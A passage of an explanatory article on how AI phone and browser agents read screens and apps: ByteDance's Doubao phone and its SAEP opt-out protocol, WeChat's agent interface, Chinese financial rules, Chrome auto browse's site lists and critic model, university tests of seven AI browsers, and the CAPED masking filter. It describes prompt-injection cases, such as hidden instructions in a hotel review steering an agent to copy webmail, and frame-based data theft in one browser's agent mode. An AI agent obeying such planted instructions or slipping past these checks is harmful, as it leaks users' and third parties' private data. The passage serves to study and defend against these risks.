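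A control for developers would do more to protect group chats. Signal could apply it to every member's device through an update, so members would not have to change a setting themselves. If Signal let some members override it, though, they could still expose the group. The control would also give developers more power over their users. A shop might use it to stop assistants from comparing prices and call this a privacy measure, and a customer who relies on an assistant to use the app would have no way around it. The EFF's approach avoids that problem, but it mostly protects people who already know about the risk.

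Apple did not immediately respond to Smalley's questions, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Whittaker is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are discussing the problem with Signal. Apple probably has less work to do than Google. iOS 27.2 can already keep Siri out of a single app without blocking screenshots, so Apple would mainly have to let developers use that control. Google would first have to build a control for individual apps.

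## The Doubao phone and letting apps refuse an agent

Signal wants a way to refuse AI access to its app without blocking its users' screenshots. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has offered app developers something close to this since September 2026, though only for its own assistant, Doubao, on two models of phone. Nine months earlier, Doubao's first attempt to operate other companies' apps set off security checks in some of the largest apps in China.

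### The first Doubao phone

ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about 495 dollars) and sold it to developers and people in the industry. Owners could ask Doubao aloud to order a meal, compare prices or answer a message, and it would open the apps it needed and tap through them.

Agents from outside companies often need an accessibility service to press buttons in other apps. Doubao instead had INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that lets software create touches and that phone makers normally reserve for their own system software, Lv, Li and Zheng reported in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. One technician told them the assistant was "essentially set up as part of the operating system". It could also read and operate apps in the background, whereas ordinary accessibility tools take over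 the screen while they work, according to 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026).

ByteDance said Doubao used the permission only after the owner agreed. It also promised that the assistant would leave payments and identity checks to the owner, and that it would not store screen content in the cloud for training.

Problems began within a day. When Doubao tried to operate WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, WeChat logged some owners out with a message about an abnormal login environment. The Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank apps displayed instructions to turn the assistant off before continuing. Users of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, had trouble logging in and had to prove they were human.

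WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security checks had probably reacted. Tencent later said Doubao had broken its rules against third-party plug-ins and automated operation, according to Cheng in *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms*.

ByteDance backed down quickly. On 3 December it withdrew Doubao's ability to operate WeChat, and on 5 December it restricted Doubao in financial apps, games and apps that pay users for activity, according to the timeline in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀* (符, 2026).

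An app cannot block touches that the operating system creates, but the company behind the app can refuse to serve the account. This works against an agent that taps, because the company's security checks can detect unusual behaviour. It is much less useful against an agent that only reads, because system software can take a screenshot without changing anything that WeChat's servers can detect.

### The dispute over protected windows

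Critics then posted videos claiming that Doubao could read far more than an ordinary app. They said it could use the READ_FRAME_BUFFER permission to take finished images from graphics memory, bypassing the normal screenshot function. They also said it read protected content, such as the on-screen keyboards where bank customers type passwords, using CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT, the permission that lets a phone maker's software capture secure windows.

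GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025) reported that ByteDance called this a misunderstanding in a statement of 13 December. The company said that Doubao used Android's native screenshot interface, respected the secure-window flag and could not capture bank keyboards. Doubao took screenshots only after an instruction from the user and sent them to a model in the cloud, which did not keep them after the task.

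The critics' account of what the permissions allow and ByteDance's account of what its software does could both be right. To prove that Doubao had read a bank keyboard, the critics would have needed something like a captured image showing the keyboard. GMT8 Press mentions no such image, and no outside test that supports ByteDance. In its statement, ByteDance explains how Doubao takes screenshots but doesn't say whether Doubao holds the two permissions.

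If Doubao does hold them, a later software update could change how it captures the screen, and a bank's app would probably not notice.

Even if ByteDance's account is accurate, it covers only windows whose developers have set the flag. Doubao can capture any other window it needs for a task and send the screenshot to the cloud.

### How an app refuses under SAEP

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026. Two days later, the first phone to carry it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale from 5,999 yuan. The new version came with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules that lets developers decide whether Doubao may operate their apps.

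A developer can refuse by building a SAEP declaration into the app or by replying to an email from ByteDance. Both have the same effect, according to 证券时报's *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议*. The refusal can cover the whole app or only certain pages and actions. SAEP has separate limits for screenshots, simulated input and changes to content, and developers can also restrict specific actions, such as publishing a post, deleting something or collecting a reward.

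Only the limit on screenshots is meant to stop Doubao from reading the screen. If a bank forbids simulated input but allows screenshots, Doubao can still read the customer's balance, though it cannot press "Send". If the bank blocks Doubao only from the page that displays login codes, Doubao can still help the customer with the rest of the app.

Refusing an agent under SAEP is more precise than setting the secure-window flag, which blanks a window in everyone's screenshots. Refusing Doubao doesn't stop users from taking screenshots, and they can still open and operate the app by hand, as 吕 (2026) noted in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*.

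However, the rules are about an assistant that operates apps, and Doubao also has a feature that lets users ask about whatever is on the display without taking a screenshot first. It is unclear whether an app that refuses to let the assistant operate it also blocks these questions. For confidentiality in a messaging app, blocking the questions may matter more than blocking taps.

### Thirty days' notice

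During SAEP's initial 30-day notice period, Doubao operated only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). As a result, 闫 (2026) reported in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车*, an article for a Chinese business magazine, some M153 owners could no longer use Doubao to call a taxi or order food.

Since the period ended on 14 October, ByteDance has treated a developer's silence as permission and has been gradually opening the remaining apps to Doubao in order of risk. Developers can still refuse at any time, but reports differ on how quickly ByteDance acts, which matters to a developer who has just discovered a leak. 证券时报 reports that a refusal takes effect immediately, while Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) says ByteDance promises a response within three working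 days and updates its public list every Wednesday.

虎嗅网's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), an opinion piece, sharply criticised the new default, comparing it to a neighbour who announces that he will come in unless you lock the door. Big companies have lawyers who follow such announcements, but a two-person company with a diary app may never have heard of SAEP.

The same piece contrasts Doubao with Apple and Google, which let developers declare the functions that an assistant may call. This contrast overstates how careful the rest of the industry is, because Siri AI and Gemini can also read the screen, and neither Apple nor Google lets a developer refuse this in the way SAEP does.

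Supporters compare SAEP to robots.txt, the file that lists what search engines may copy from a website. 华龙网's *豆包手机助手，为何被百余款App“拒绝”？* (2026), a CCTV News report, says that websites resisted search engines at first and that the file later became a common standard. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told CCTV that apps' security systems often mistake user-authorised agents for malicious software, and that with a standard declaration ByteDance would not have to negotiate with every app separately.

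Robots.txt also allows access unless a site forbids it. But the owner of a public website has chosen to show its pages to strangers, which is not true of a bank's customer or someone in a private chat.

### Who enforces a refusal

Robots.txt works only if the search engine obeys it. SAEP is supposed to be stronger. According to 闫's summary of its first page, the restrictions apply where the phone's system grants important abilities, so they don't depend only on the agent's self-restraint.

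Suppose Doubao requests a screenshot of a shopping app. A policy module in the system checks which agent is making the request, the phone's basic security rules, what the app's developer has declared and what the user has authorised, then allows or refuses the request. A log records the agent, the time, the screen and action requested, the rule applied and the outcome.

If the system works as described, an attacker's instructions on a web page could not make Doubao take a screenshot that the module forbids. The design resembles Android's enforcement of the secure-window flag in that respect.

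But ByteDance wrote the rules and leads the assistant's design, and its partner Nubia makes the phone. A developer who suspects a breach would need the log, which is either on the user's phone or held by the companies the developer suspects. Nobody outside the partnership has an obvious way to confirm that the module refuses what it should.

SAEP also applies only to Doubao, so it doesn't restrict another company's agent on the same phone, or malware. An app's refusal may not cover its content when that content appears elsewhere on the phone. If a WeChat message appears as a notification while Doubao is taking a screenshot of a map, the screenshot could include the message even though WeChat has refused Doubao access.

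Other companies decide for themselves what their agents may do in each app. According to 闫, Anthropic lets Claude view but not control browsers and trading platforms, lets it click but not type in code editors, and gives it wider access to other apps. These limits can prevent an unwanted trade, but they do not keep the trader's account private, and the app's developer has no say in them.

### The apps that refused

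ByteDance published its list of apps that refuse the agent on 14 October. Press counts range from 151 to 155, presumably because the company added apps during the day. 极客公园's final count of 155 included 66 apps from the Tencent group, 23 from the Alibaba group, 14 from the video group Kuaishou and 11 from the delivery group Meituan. The list included WeChat, Taobao and the payment app Alipay, as well as apps from several banks and China's three big telephone companies.

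The list gives no reasons. 吕 suggests that messaging apps worry about private conversations, shops about mistaken orders and refunds, banks about identity checks, and games about cheating. These concerns are plausible but do not explain why DeepSeek and Kimi, which make AI chatbots, also refused. 吕 attributes their refusal to competition, since a chatbot company would not want a rival's assistant to stand between it and its users.

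The same motive could apply to Tencent and Alibaba. A customer who asks Doubao to find the best phone may never see Taobao's recommendations or advertisements, and both companies are building their own agents. SAEP lets developers refuse an agent without giving a reason, so it treats a bank protecting its customers the same as a shop protecting its advertising.

Some companies may also have blocked the phone itself. On 24 September, during the notice period, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said Doubao had not touched Tencent's games. Yicai reported three weeks later that the cause was still unconfirmed. If Tencent's security checks reacted to the phone, they logged players out for having an assistant that the players had not used in the game. Developers who do not trust ByteDance's enforcement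 may well prefer blocking the whole phone, even though it is much cruder than a SAEP refusal.

### WeChat's own door for agents

Tencent does not object to every phone assistant. Cheng cites Tencent sources who say that by June 2026 the company was working with Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, Oppo and Vivo on an agent-to-agent interface, and that several manufacturers had finished connecting to it.

When a user asks the phone's assistant to send someone a WeChat message, the assistant interprets the request and passes it to WeChat's own agent over an encrypted channel. WeChat carries out the action in the background and returns the result. At first, the interface supports only messages to named contacts and audio or video calls.

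The phone's assistant does not need to read WeChat's screen. It has access to the message it passes on, but not to the rest of the conversation, which a screenshot of the open chat would include. The method is also more reliable, because an agent that works by tapping may press the wrong button or choose the wrong person when WeChat changes its layout.

Under the arrangement, which Tencent calls dual authorization, an agent needs the consent of both the user and the app's developer before it acts in an app. The idea was already circulating when the first Doubao phone launched. That day, a Chinese committee on cloud-computing standards issued guidelines prohibiting agents from imitating a user to get around an app's verification measures. Lv and colleagues added at the time that a working system of dual authorization would take longer.

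The drawback is that Tencent decides what the interface can do and who can use it. Someone who wants a summary of a long group chat cannot get it through an interface that only sends messages and places calls. One Tencent insider told Cheng's sources at 36Kr, a Chinese business site, that the company would open the channel on its own schedule. Negotiating such access takes a long time, and no assistant maker could do it for every app. An agent that reads the screen, however, can try any app immediately.

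The interface also does not remove a phone assistant's existing ability to take screenshots. The assistant stays out of the chat because of the manufacturer's agreement with Tencent and WeChat's power to cut off a partner that breaks it.

### Stricter rules for financial apps

Chinese banks and technology companies have written an industry standard for agents in finance that bars access by default. The standard, which 虎嗅网 quotes, forbids third-party agents on phones from using system permissions to read or operate a financial app's screens automatically unless the financial institution has authorised it. A bank is therefore covered even if it never responds to emails about SAEP.

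The standard lists reading separately from operating, so an agent that only reads a balance without permission also breaks it. Its drafters include the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, UnionPay, Ant, Huawei, Tencent Cloud and Volcano Engine, which is part of ByteDance. ByteDance therefore helped write a rule that requires a bank's permission first, while its own protocol, SAEP, assumes other developers' permission unless they object. ByteDance could reply that a bank balance deserves more care than a weather forecast, and SAEP does open riskier apps later. But private messages are also sensitive, and a messaging company still has to object because the standard covers only finance.

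A Beijing financial-technology alliance and 15 institutions have gone further, jointly calling for agents not to read the screen, simulate taps or take control in a financial app without the institution's explicit authorization, as 第一财经's *北京金融科技产业联盟联合15家机构发起倡议* (2026) reported on 30 October 2026. They also called for anyone who takes screenshots or recordings to follow the app's security policy and not bypass or weaken its existing protection.

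That last condition directly addresses the December dispute. It means that an assistant with permission to capture secure windows should not use that permission on a bank's keyboard. The 15 include Huawei, which makes phones and so can grant such permissions to its own software, but not ByteDance or ZTE.

Both documents describe what companies expect of their peers, but neither is a law, so a bank that wants certainty still has to set the secure-window flag and watch for suspicious behaviour. China's payment association, guided by the central bank, has also issued guidelines with a "know your agent" mechanism. According to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026), the guidelines are meant to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions, which is a different problem from an agent reading the screen.

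### Whose consent should count

On an earnings call in May 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, argued that an operating system that serves users through an agent has to protect the apps on it and get reasonable permission from their developers. Otherwise, in his view, it is taking from the apps instead of managing the platform neutrally.

A company also has a fair claim to be asked before an agent uses its app, because it may have to pay for damage the agent causes. A bank or shop has to deal with the consequences when an agent sends money to the wrong person or leaks an account number, and nobody has settled who is responsible if an attacker has taken over the agent.

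Five legal scholars whom 闫 quotes take the other side. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University argues that an agent only assists the user or acts on the user's behalf, so the legal effects of its actions belong to the user, whatever technique it uses. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law argues from people's rights over their own data, including the right to move it between apps, that a platform should not turn its permission into a barrier. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University warns that dual authorization would restrict everyday use and make agents much more expensive to develop.

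The article favors Doubao and quotes no scholar who disagrees, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese lawyers in general see the question. Still, the argument is strong for a person's own orders or bank balance. If I may hire someone to read my bank statement, it is hard to see why the bank should be able to forbid me to use software to do the same.

The user's consent is a weaker justification for the agent's access in two situations. The first is when an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions. Huang Yinxu of Renmin University says the user bears the consequences as long as the agent accurately carries out the user's instructions, but in this case the agent does not, and the user never agreed to its actions. The second is when the agent reads a conversation, because one person's right to move their own data does not obviously include the right to send a friend's words to ByteDance's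 servers. Requiring the developer's consent does not solve this either, since Tencent cannot consent on the friend's behalf.

Chinese industry standards disagree about this too. The China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), issued two months before the Doubao phone, says that third-party apps should not demand extra authorization that interferes with the user's control. None of the large app companies helped draft it.

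Under the association's standard, agents should not make payments, change passwords or accept contracts for the user. The standard classes reading the screen as sensitive, so the agent must display a reminder and let the user stop it at any time. Agents should also process sensitive data on the device when they can, which fits poorly with an assistant that sends its screenshots to the cloud.

| Rule | If the developer says nothing | Whose consent the agent needs | Agents covered |
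|---|---|---|---|
| SAEP | Doubao may operate the app, with riskier apps opening later | The user's, unless the developer refuses | Doubao on two Nubia phones |
| WeChat's agent interface | Not applicable, since Tencent runs it | The user's and Tencent's | Assistants that Tencent has connected |
| Financial-sector standard | The agent may not read or operate the app | The financial institution's | Third-party agents on phones |
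| Software association's standard | The agent may act | The user's | Agents on phones, computers and wearable devices |

Companies outside China are having the same argument. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an American AI company, over a browser agent that shops for its users. Perplexity answered that people have a right to choose their own AI tools.

### China's policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other Chinese government bodies issued the country's first policy framework for AI agents (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). The framework calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorization, and decisions that an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent decides and the final say over it, and an agent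 must not exceed the user's authorization.

This passage mentions the user's authorization and not the developer's, which helps the scholars' side. But the policy leaves open whether an app may refuse an action the user has authorized, such as when a user tells Doubao to open WeChat and Tencent blocks it.

The framework also sorts agents by risk. In sensitive sectors, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's regulator decide where agents may operate, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the government relies more on companies' self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. SAEP is an example of self-regulation, though CCTV's report says regulators will still need to give guidance before one company's proposal can become an industry standard.

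Financial regulators could therefore make the banks' rule binding. Private messaging is harder to classify, because a chat app is part of daily life but may hold more secrets than a bank account. The policy encourages work on digital identities for agents and on common standards for connecting them to apps. If agents had reliable identities, an app could tell Doubao from malware and treat them differently. The security checks that logged out WeChat users in December 2025 apparently could not do this.

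## Chrome's limits on what a browser agent may read

SAEP lets developers block an agent app by app. This helps little with a web browser, a single app that may display the user's bank account, webmail and medical records. But browsers already keep websites separate, and Google has tried to extend that separation to auto browse, the Chrome agent that lets Gemini click, type and move between websites.

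Google launched auto browse in January 2026. The agent opens a marked tab of its own and works there while the user visits other sites, as 9to5Google (2026) described at the time. Chrome performs the clicks on the user's device, but the model runs in the cloud. Paying subscribers in the United States got the agent on Android in August, as Sood (2026) reported in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*. By October Google had extended it to India, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

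### Two lists of websites

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin from reading a page from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address. A bank and a shop have different origins, so a malicious shop's page cannot read the user's bank balance from another tab.

An agent can undo this protection, because it carries information between sites as part of its work and often has access to the user's accounts. If an attacker's instructions on one site take over the agent, the attacker may be able to read another site through it.

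*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google design in which Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. Gemini may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome does not send the model anything from any other origin, and the agent can pass what it has read only to read-writable origins.

The lists also apply to frames, which are parts of a page that come from another site, such as advertisements. If an advertiser's origin is not on a list, the model should receive the page without the advertisement.

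Parker acknowledged that Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable list, so it could not let the agent read a site without also letting it act there. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described only a limit to sites relevant to the task, with no separate list for reading.

### Who adds a site

The model that plans the task reads web pages, so an attacker can influence it. Google therefore does not let this planner add sites by itself. Before the planner can open a new site, a second Gemini model checks whether the site is relevant to the user's request. This model is a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic, which also checks the agent's other actions. The same critic checks any attempt by a page to send the agent to a new site without the planner's involvement.

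Google gives the critic a description of the proposed action but no web page content, so instructions hidden in a hotel review or advertisement cannot reach it directly. An attacker could still try to make the planner propose an action that looks reasonable. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) object that Google has not made clear how it determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

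Chrome's code can enforce the list, but a model decides what goes on it. Some other checks don't depend on a model's judgement. Chrome compares each site with a separate list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and asks the user before the agent enters. It also requires any web address the model writes to be a known, public one. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to send private details to the attacker's server by including them in the address of a page it opens.

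Some of these checks are visible in code that Chromium (2025) publishes. In a copy from June 2026, Chrome checks a new destination in this order:

1. If the user's employer has explicitly allowed or blocked the site, Chrome follows that rule and skips the remaining steps.
2. Chrome consults a fixed list of permitted and forbidden sites.
3. If the destination has the same origin as the current page, the agent may continue.
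4. If the site is on the sensitive list, Chrome asks the user, unless the user has already approved it during the task.
5. If the agent has already used the site, or Google's server has told it to, the agent may continue.
6. For any other site, Chrome can ask Google's server, ask the user or let the agent through.

Under the default settings published with this code (Chromium, 2025), Chrome takes the last option in step 6 and lets the agent through without asking anyone. This is much weaker than Parker's design, though it may not be what users get. Google can change such settings remotely, and its servers may check a site before telling Chrome to open it. If they do, the protection depends on a check that outsiders cannot inspect in Chrome's code.

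A stricter design would keep web pages away from the planner as well. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested one in which the planner writes a complete plan before anything appears on the screen. The plan includes branches for what might happen, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A separate model then looks at the screen and reports which branch applies. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. Attackers could not add new steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could still make the agent follow the wrong branch. The design does little for confidentiality, because the second model still reads whatever is on the screen.

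### Comparing hotel prices with webmail open

Suppose a user asks auto browse to find the cheapest of three hotels in Lisbon while their webmail is open in another tab. Once the user starts the plan Gemini proposes, the agent opens its own tab and visits the three hotels' sites, which the critic should accept because they match the request. The webmail is unrelated to the request, so Chrome should not send the inbox to the model or let the agent open it. An agent that captured the whole desktop could read the inbox by accident if it were visible beside the hotel sites.

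Suppose a review on a hotel's site contains hidden instructions to open the user's webmail and copy the latest message. The planner may follow them and propose opening the webmail site. The critic receives the proposal but not the review, compares it with the user's request for hotel prices, and should refuse. If the critic wrongly approves the proposal, Chrome's code might not stop the agent under the June defaults unless webmail is on the sensitive list. Parker's examples of sensitive sites do not include webmail.

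The outcome also changes if the user asks the agent to check the prices against an old booking confirmation. Webmail is then relevant, so the agent may read it. The agent may also still type on the hotel sites, so malicious instructions could tell it to paste part of an email into a box for special requests. The lists would allow this because they control which sites the agent may write to, not what information it may write there. The critic or a request for the user's confirmation would have to stop it.

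The email can also reach Gemini without the webmail tab. Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* describes connections to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and explains that users can let Gemini use up to ten open tabs. A user who shares the webmail tab to ask about a flight also makes it available to the planner in that session. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may use data from connected apps to complete a task and may share the user's information with the sites it visits.

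In October 2026, Google added another way for Chrome to use email. Chrome's autofill can now take order numbers, package tracking details and flight bookings from Gmail and suggest them in forms on other sites, as Oberoi (2026) reported in *Chrome can now pull autofill suggestions straight from Gmail*. Users must have turned on Personal Intelligence, the setting that lets Gemini draw on their Google data. The feature only suggests text, so it does not mean that the agent reads the inbox during every hotel search, but email can still reach Chrome's AI features after the user closes the webmail tab.

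### When private content is on the permitted page

Site-level limits work badly when a page contains both what the agent needs and what the user wants to hide. To find a hotel booking confirmation, for example, the agent has to open the inbox, where the subject line of a doctor's message may appear directly above the hotel's. Both messages come from the same origin, so Chrome's lists have to allow both or neither.

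Logging in to the hotel's site causes a similar problem, because the page may then show the user's home address or the last digits of a card number next to the room price. All seven AI browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested read pages as the logged-in user would see them, including text the user would have to scroll down to see, so the user may not notice everything the agent has read.

A website could move private details into a frame with a different origin, which Chrome could then withhold from the model. The site's developer would have to rebuild the page, and the approach would work only if Chrome did withhold the frame. The alternative is to mask the details.

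Browsers could also let developers label parts of a page. Participants at a meeting of the web standards body W3C (2025) discussed having browsers enforce what an agent may see and letting sites mark some content as untrusted. One participant pointed out that a publisher who does not want AI companies copying its articles would have a reason to mark every article as untrusted and every advertisement as trusted. A browser therefore could not assume that such labels are accurate.

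### What the tests found

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, tested the seven browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built simple pages about a fictional person named Alice, put some details about her in frames or other tabs, and asked each agent about them. They tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, with and without its Agent Mode.

| Agent | Read frames from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Read a hidden password | Typed text when a page told it to |
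|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

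Gemini kept to the tab limit in this test, which supports the hotel example. It did not separate frames from different sites, even though Parker's design calls for this. The missing read-only list may explain why. Chromium's code from June also includes a screenshot method that can blank frames from other sites, but it is off by default.

Whether an agent can read frames matters because an advertisement in a frame could attack the page around it. The researchers carried out attacks in both directions in ChatGPT Atlas's Agent Mode, where a malicious frame stole content from the surrounding page and a malicious page stole content from a frame inside it. They found the conditions for the same attack in Chrome's auto browse, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but did not find a prompt injection that worked on them. Their search was limited because developing sophisticated injections was not their aim.

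In the test, Gemini also carried its conversation from one tab to another. If the user had asked it to summarise an email earlier in the same chat, the summary could still be available while it compared hotels. Limits on which pages the agent may open do not remove information already in the conversation.

These results come from a small set of manual tests, so they do not show how often each agent would fail. They also do not always show whether an agent was limited by code or by its training. Firefox clearly enforced its limit in code, because it gave the model only the text of the main page. When Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to follow instructions on a page, the researchers attributed this to the models' training, which a better-written attack might overcome. They recommend that people avoid AI browsers for now. The companies have had most of a year to change their products since then,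 so the table may be out of date.

Even limits in code depend on how well the developer has separated the parts of the browser. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues started with control of the process that displays a malicious page and broke the separation between sites in all nine AI browsers and browser extensions they tested. They did not test Chrome's own agent.

Google tests its agent with automatically generated attacks, but Parker doesn't report how often they succeed. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking the agent's limits. According to The Hacker News (2025), qualifying attacks include ones that extract sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to approve. The reward may not cover cases where an agent reads a doctor's email unnecessarily but sends it only to Google's model.

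### Employers' rules

Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies that let a company's administrator turn auto browse off, or allow or block it on particular web addresses. When Google published the May 2026 version, auto browse was not yet available to managed users. By August, Berschadski was describing employees using it at work.

Berschadski also explains that Chrome limits the agent's access to what the employee can access. If a company does not let a junior accountant open the payroll system or export data from it, the accountant's agent cannot do so either. This prevents employees from using an agent to get around their own restrictions.

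But it does not give the agent less access than the employee. A payroll manager may read everyone's salary, so the manager's agent may too, even if its task is only to book a meeting room. The company would need a narrower rule for the agent, such as one that blocks it from the payroll site.

Google also sells data-loss rules, which inspect data as it moves and can stop an employee or agent from sending financial or personal data to a public AI service. Unlike a site limit, such a rule can let the agent open a page but block some of its contents from leaving. However, like the filter in Recall, it must first detect the sensitive data. Chrome labels the agent's visits in the browsing history, which helps an employee see later where it went.

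Chrome's code enforces the address lists, so they apply regardless of what the model outputs. However, when the agent navigates to a site that the employer has explicitly allowed, Chromium's code skips the prompt for sensitive sites. An administrator who allows a bank's site to save time may therefore remove a warning that employees would otherwise have received.

### Letting the user take over

Other designs restrict the agent at particular moments or run it in a separate environment. In the simplest design, the agent stops and the user takes over to enter a password or login code. When OpenAI launched its browser agent Operator in January 2025, the company promised that the agent would not take screenshots of what users typed while they were in control.

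The developer can enforce this pause in the code that takes the screenshots. Deciding when to pause is harder, because the agent may fail to recognise a login page and ask for help. The handover does not depend on the model if the user starts it by pressing a button.

Users can click "Take over task" in Chrome at any time, and Gemini may also ask them to complete a purchase, accept terms of service or create an account. Chromium's code cancels the agent's current actions when the user takes over. Google does not explain on its help page whether the model also stops receiving the contents of the tab, so the button may not offer the same privacy that OpenAI promises.

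The protection ends when the user returns control to the agent. After a login, the agent can read whatever the account page shows. If the user returns control before submitting the form, an agent that can read hidden text, as two in the Washington test could, might recover the masked password.

### Filling a login without showing it

In Chrome, Google Password Manager can fill in a login for Gemini without giving it the password. Gemini first asks to log in, and the browser shows the user a list of saved accounts. The user picks one and gives permission, either for that occasion or for later visits. Users can later remove a site from the list of sites where Gemini may log in automatically.

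This protection is in code, because the password manager never sends the password to the model. But the website receives the password through a field on the page, so the browser must also keep the agent from reading that field. Gemini did not read hidden passwords in the Washington test, though the researchers could not always tell whether code or training produced such results.

Once an agent is logged in to webmail, it can read the messages even if the password is hidden from it. Google now lets Gemini Spark, another of its agents, use accounts the user is already logged in to and credentials saved in Chrome, according to Sood (2026), in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*. The user has to give permission, and a user who cares more about the messages than the password should be careful about giving it.

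### A separate browser or computer

The agent can also work in an environment without the user's other windows. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes an agent that uses a remote browser, which the user can view, take control of, and hand back to the agent. During the hotel search, this agent could not accidentally capture webmail on the user's laptop, because the laptop's screen never appears in the remote browser.

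Google gives similar advice to developers who build their own agents with Gemini. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer*, Google recommends using a virtual machine, a container (an isolated environment for running software) or a dedicated browser profile with limited permissions. It also recommends lists of permitted or forbidden sites, and considers a list of permitted sites safer.

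A virtual machine protects the screen better than a separate browser profile does. The virtual machine has its own desktop, so a screenshot taken inside it contains only what is open there. A separate profile keeps the user's saved logins away from the agent, but its window is on the same desktop as everything else, so a full-display screenshot can still capture a Signal chat beside the browser.

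With a virtual machine or remote browser, the software that runs it enforces the separation, so the model does not have to ignore anything. This is the strongest of these designs for keeping unrelated windows private. It is less convenient, because the agent starts without the files and logins that make an agent useful on the user's own computer, and any that the user adds become available to the agent. If the user logs in to webmail in the remote browser to retrieve the booking confirmation, the agent can again see the doctor's message in the inbox.

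When someone shares a Gemini Agent chat, Google includes screenshots of what the agent did in the remote browser, and anyone with the link can open them. A user who shares a hotel comparison with a friend might also share a screenshot of their inbox.

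## Masking screenshots before a model sees them

A masking filter can try to hide a doctor's message while leaving a hotel booking in the same inbox visible, which Chrome's lists of websites cannot do. The filter covers the message before the screenshot leaves the device.

The filter has to find private information and determine how much of it the agent needs. Recall's sensitive-information filter looks for things like card numbers regardless of what the user is doing, but whether an agent needs a contact's name can depend on the task. *CAPED*, a design published by researchers in Hong Kong and mainland China in June 2026, therefore starts from the user's instruction.

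### Filtering a message list

Suppose a user tells an agent to send Bob a message in WhatsApp. The list of chats shows Bob's name, a dozen other names, everyone's profile pictures and the first line of each person's latest message. The filter handles this screen in five steps:

1. A small language model on the phone reads the instruction and records what the task needs: the app (WhatsApp), the subject (Bob) and the type of subject (a person). The filter also replaces Bob's name in the instruction with a label such as PERSON_1, since the remote model would otherwise learn the name from there.
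2. The filter checks which app is open and sets a default. On a settings page, everything starts visible. In a photo gallery, text starts visible and pictures start covered. In a messaging app, both start covered.
3. Other software divides the screenshot into separate pieces of text, icons and pictures.
4. The filter uncovers what the task needs. A piece of text qualifies if it contains Bob's name or is close enough to it in meaning. For a picture, another model checks whether it shows the requested subject or is a navigation button.
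5. The filter draws the version to send. Bob's row appears with PERSON_1 in place of his name, and the other chats appear as blue-grey boxes.

The remote model can now tell the phone to tap PERSON_1's row without learning who Bob is or who else the user talks to.

The matching is fairly crude. The filter would presumably uncover a line such as "Lunch with Bob?" in someone else's chat because it contains the target's name. Requests without a named target, such as "check my latest order", are even harder to handle. The filter treats them as open-ended and uncovers relevant content throughout the app.

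If the agent tries to tap a covered area, the filter can ask the user whether to uncover it for that one action. This happened only three times in the researchers' recorded runs, and each time the test software approved the request automatically.

### Missed messages and covered buttons

If the filter misses a private message, the message goes to the server. The agent finishes the task as usual, so the user has no reason to suspect a leak, and nobody can take the message back. If the filter covers the "Send" button by mistake, nothing leaks, but the agent gets stuck or taps the wrong thing. The user will probably notice and can finish the task by hand.

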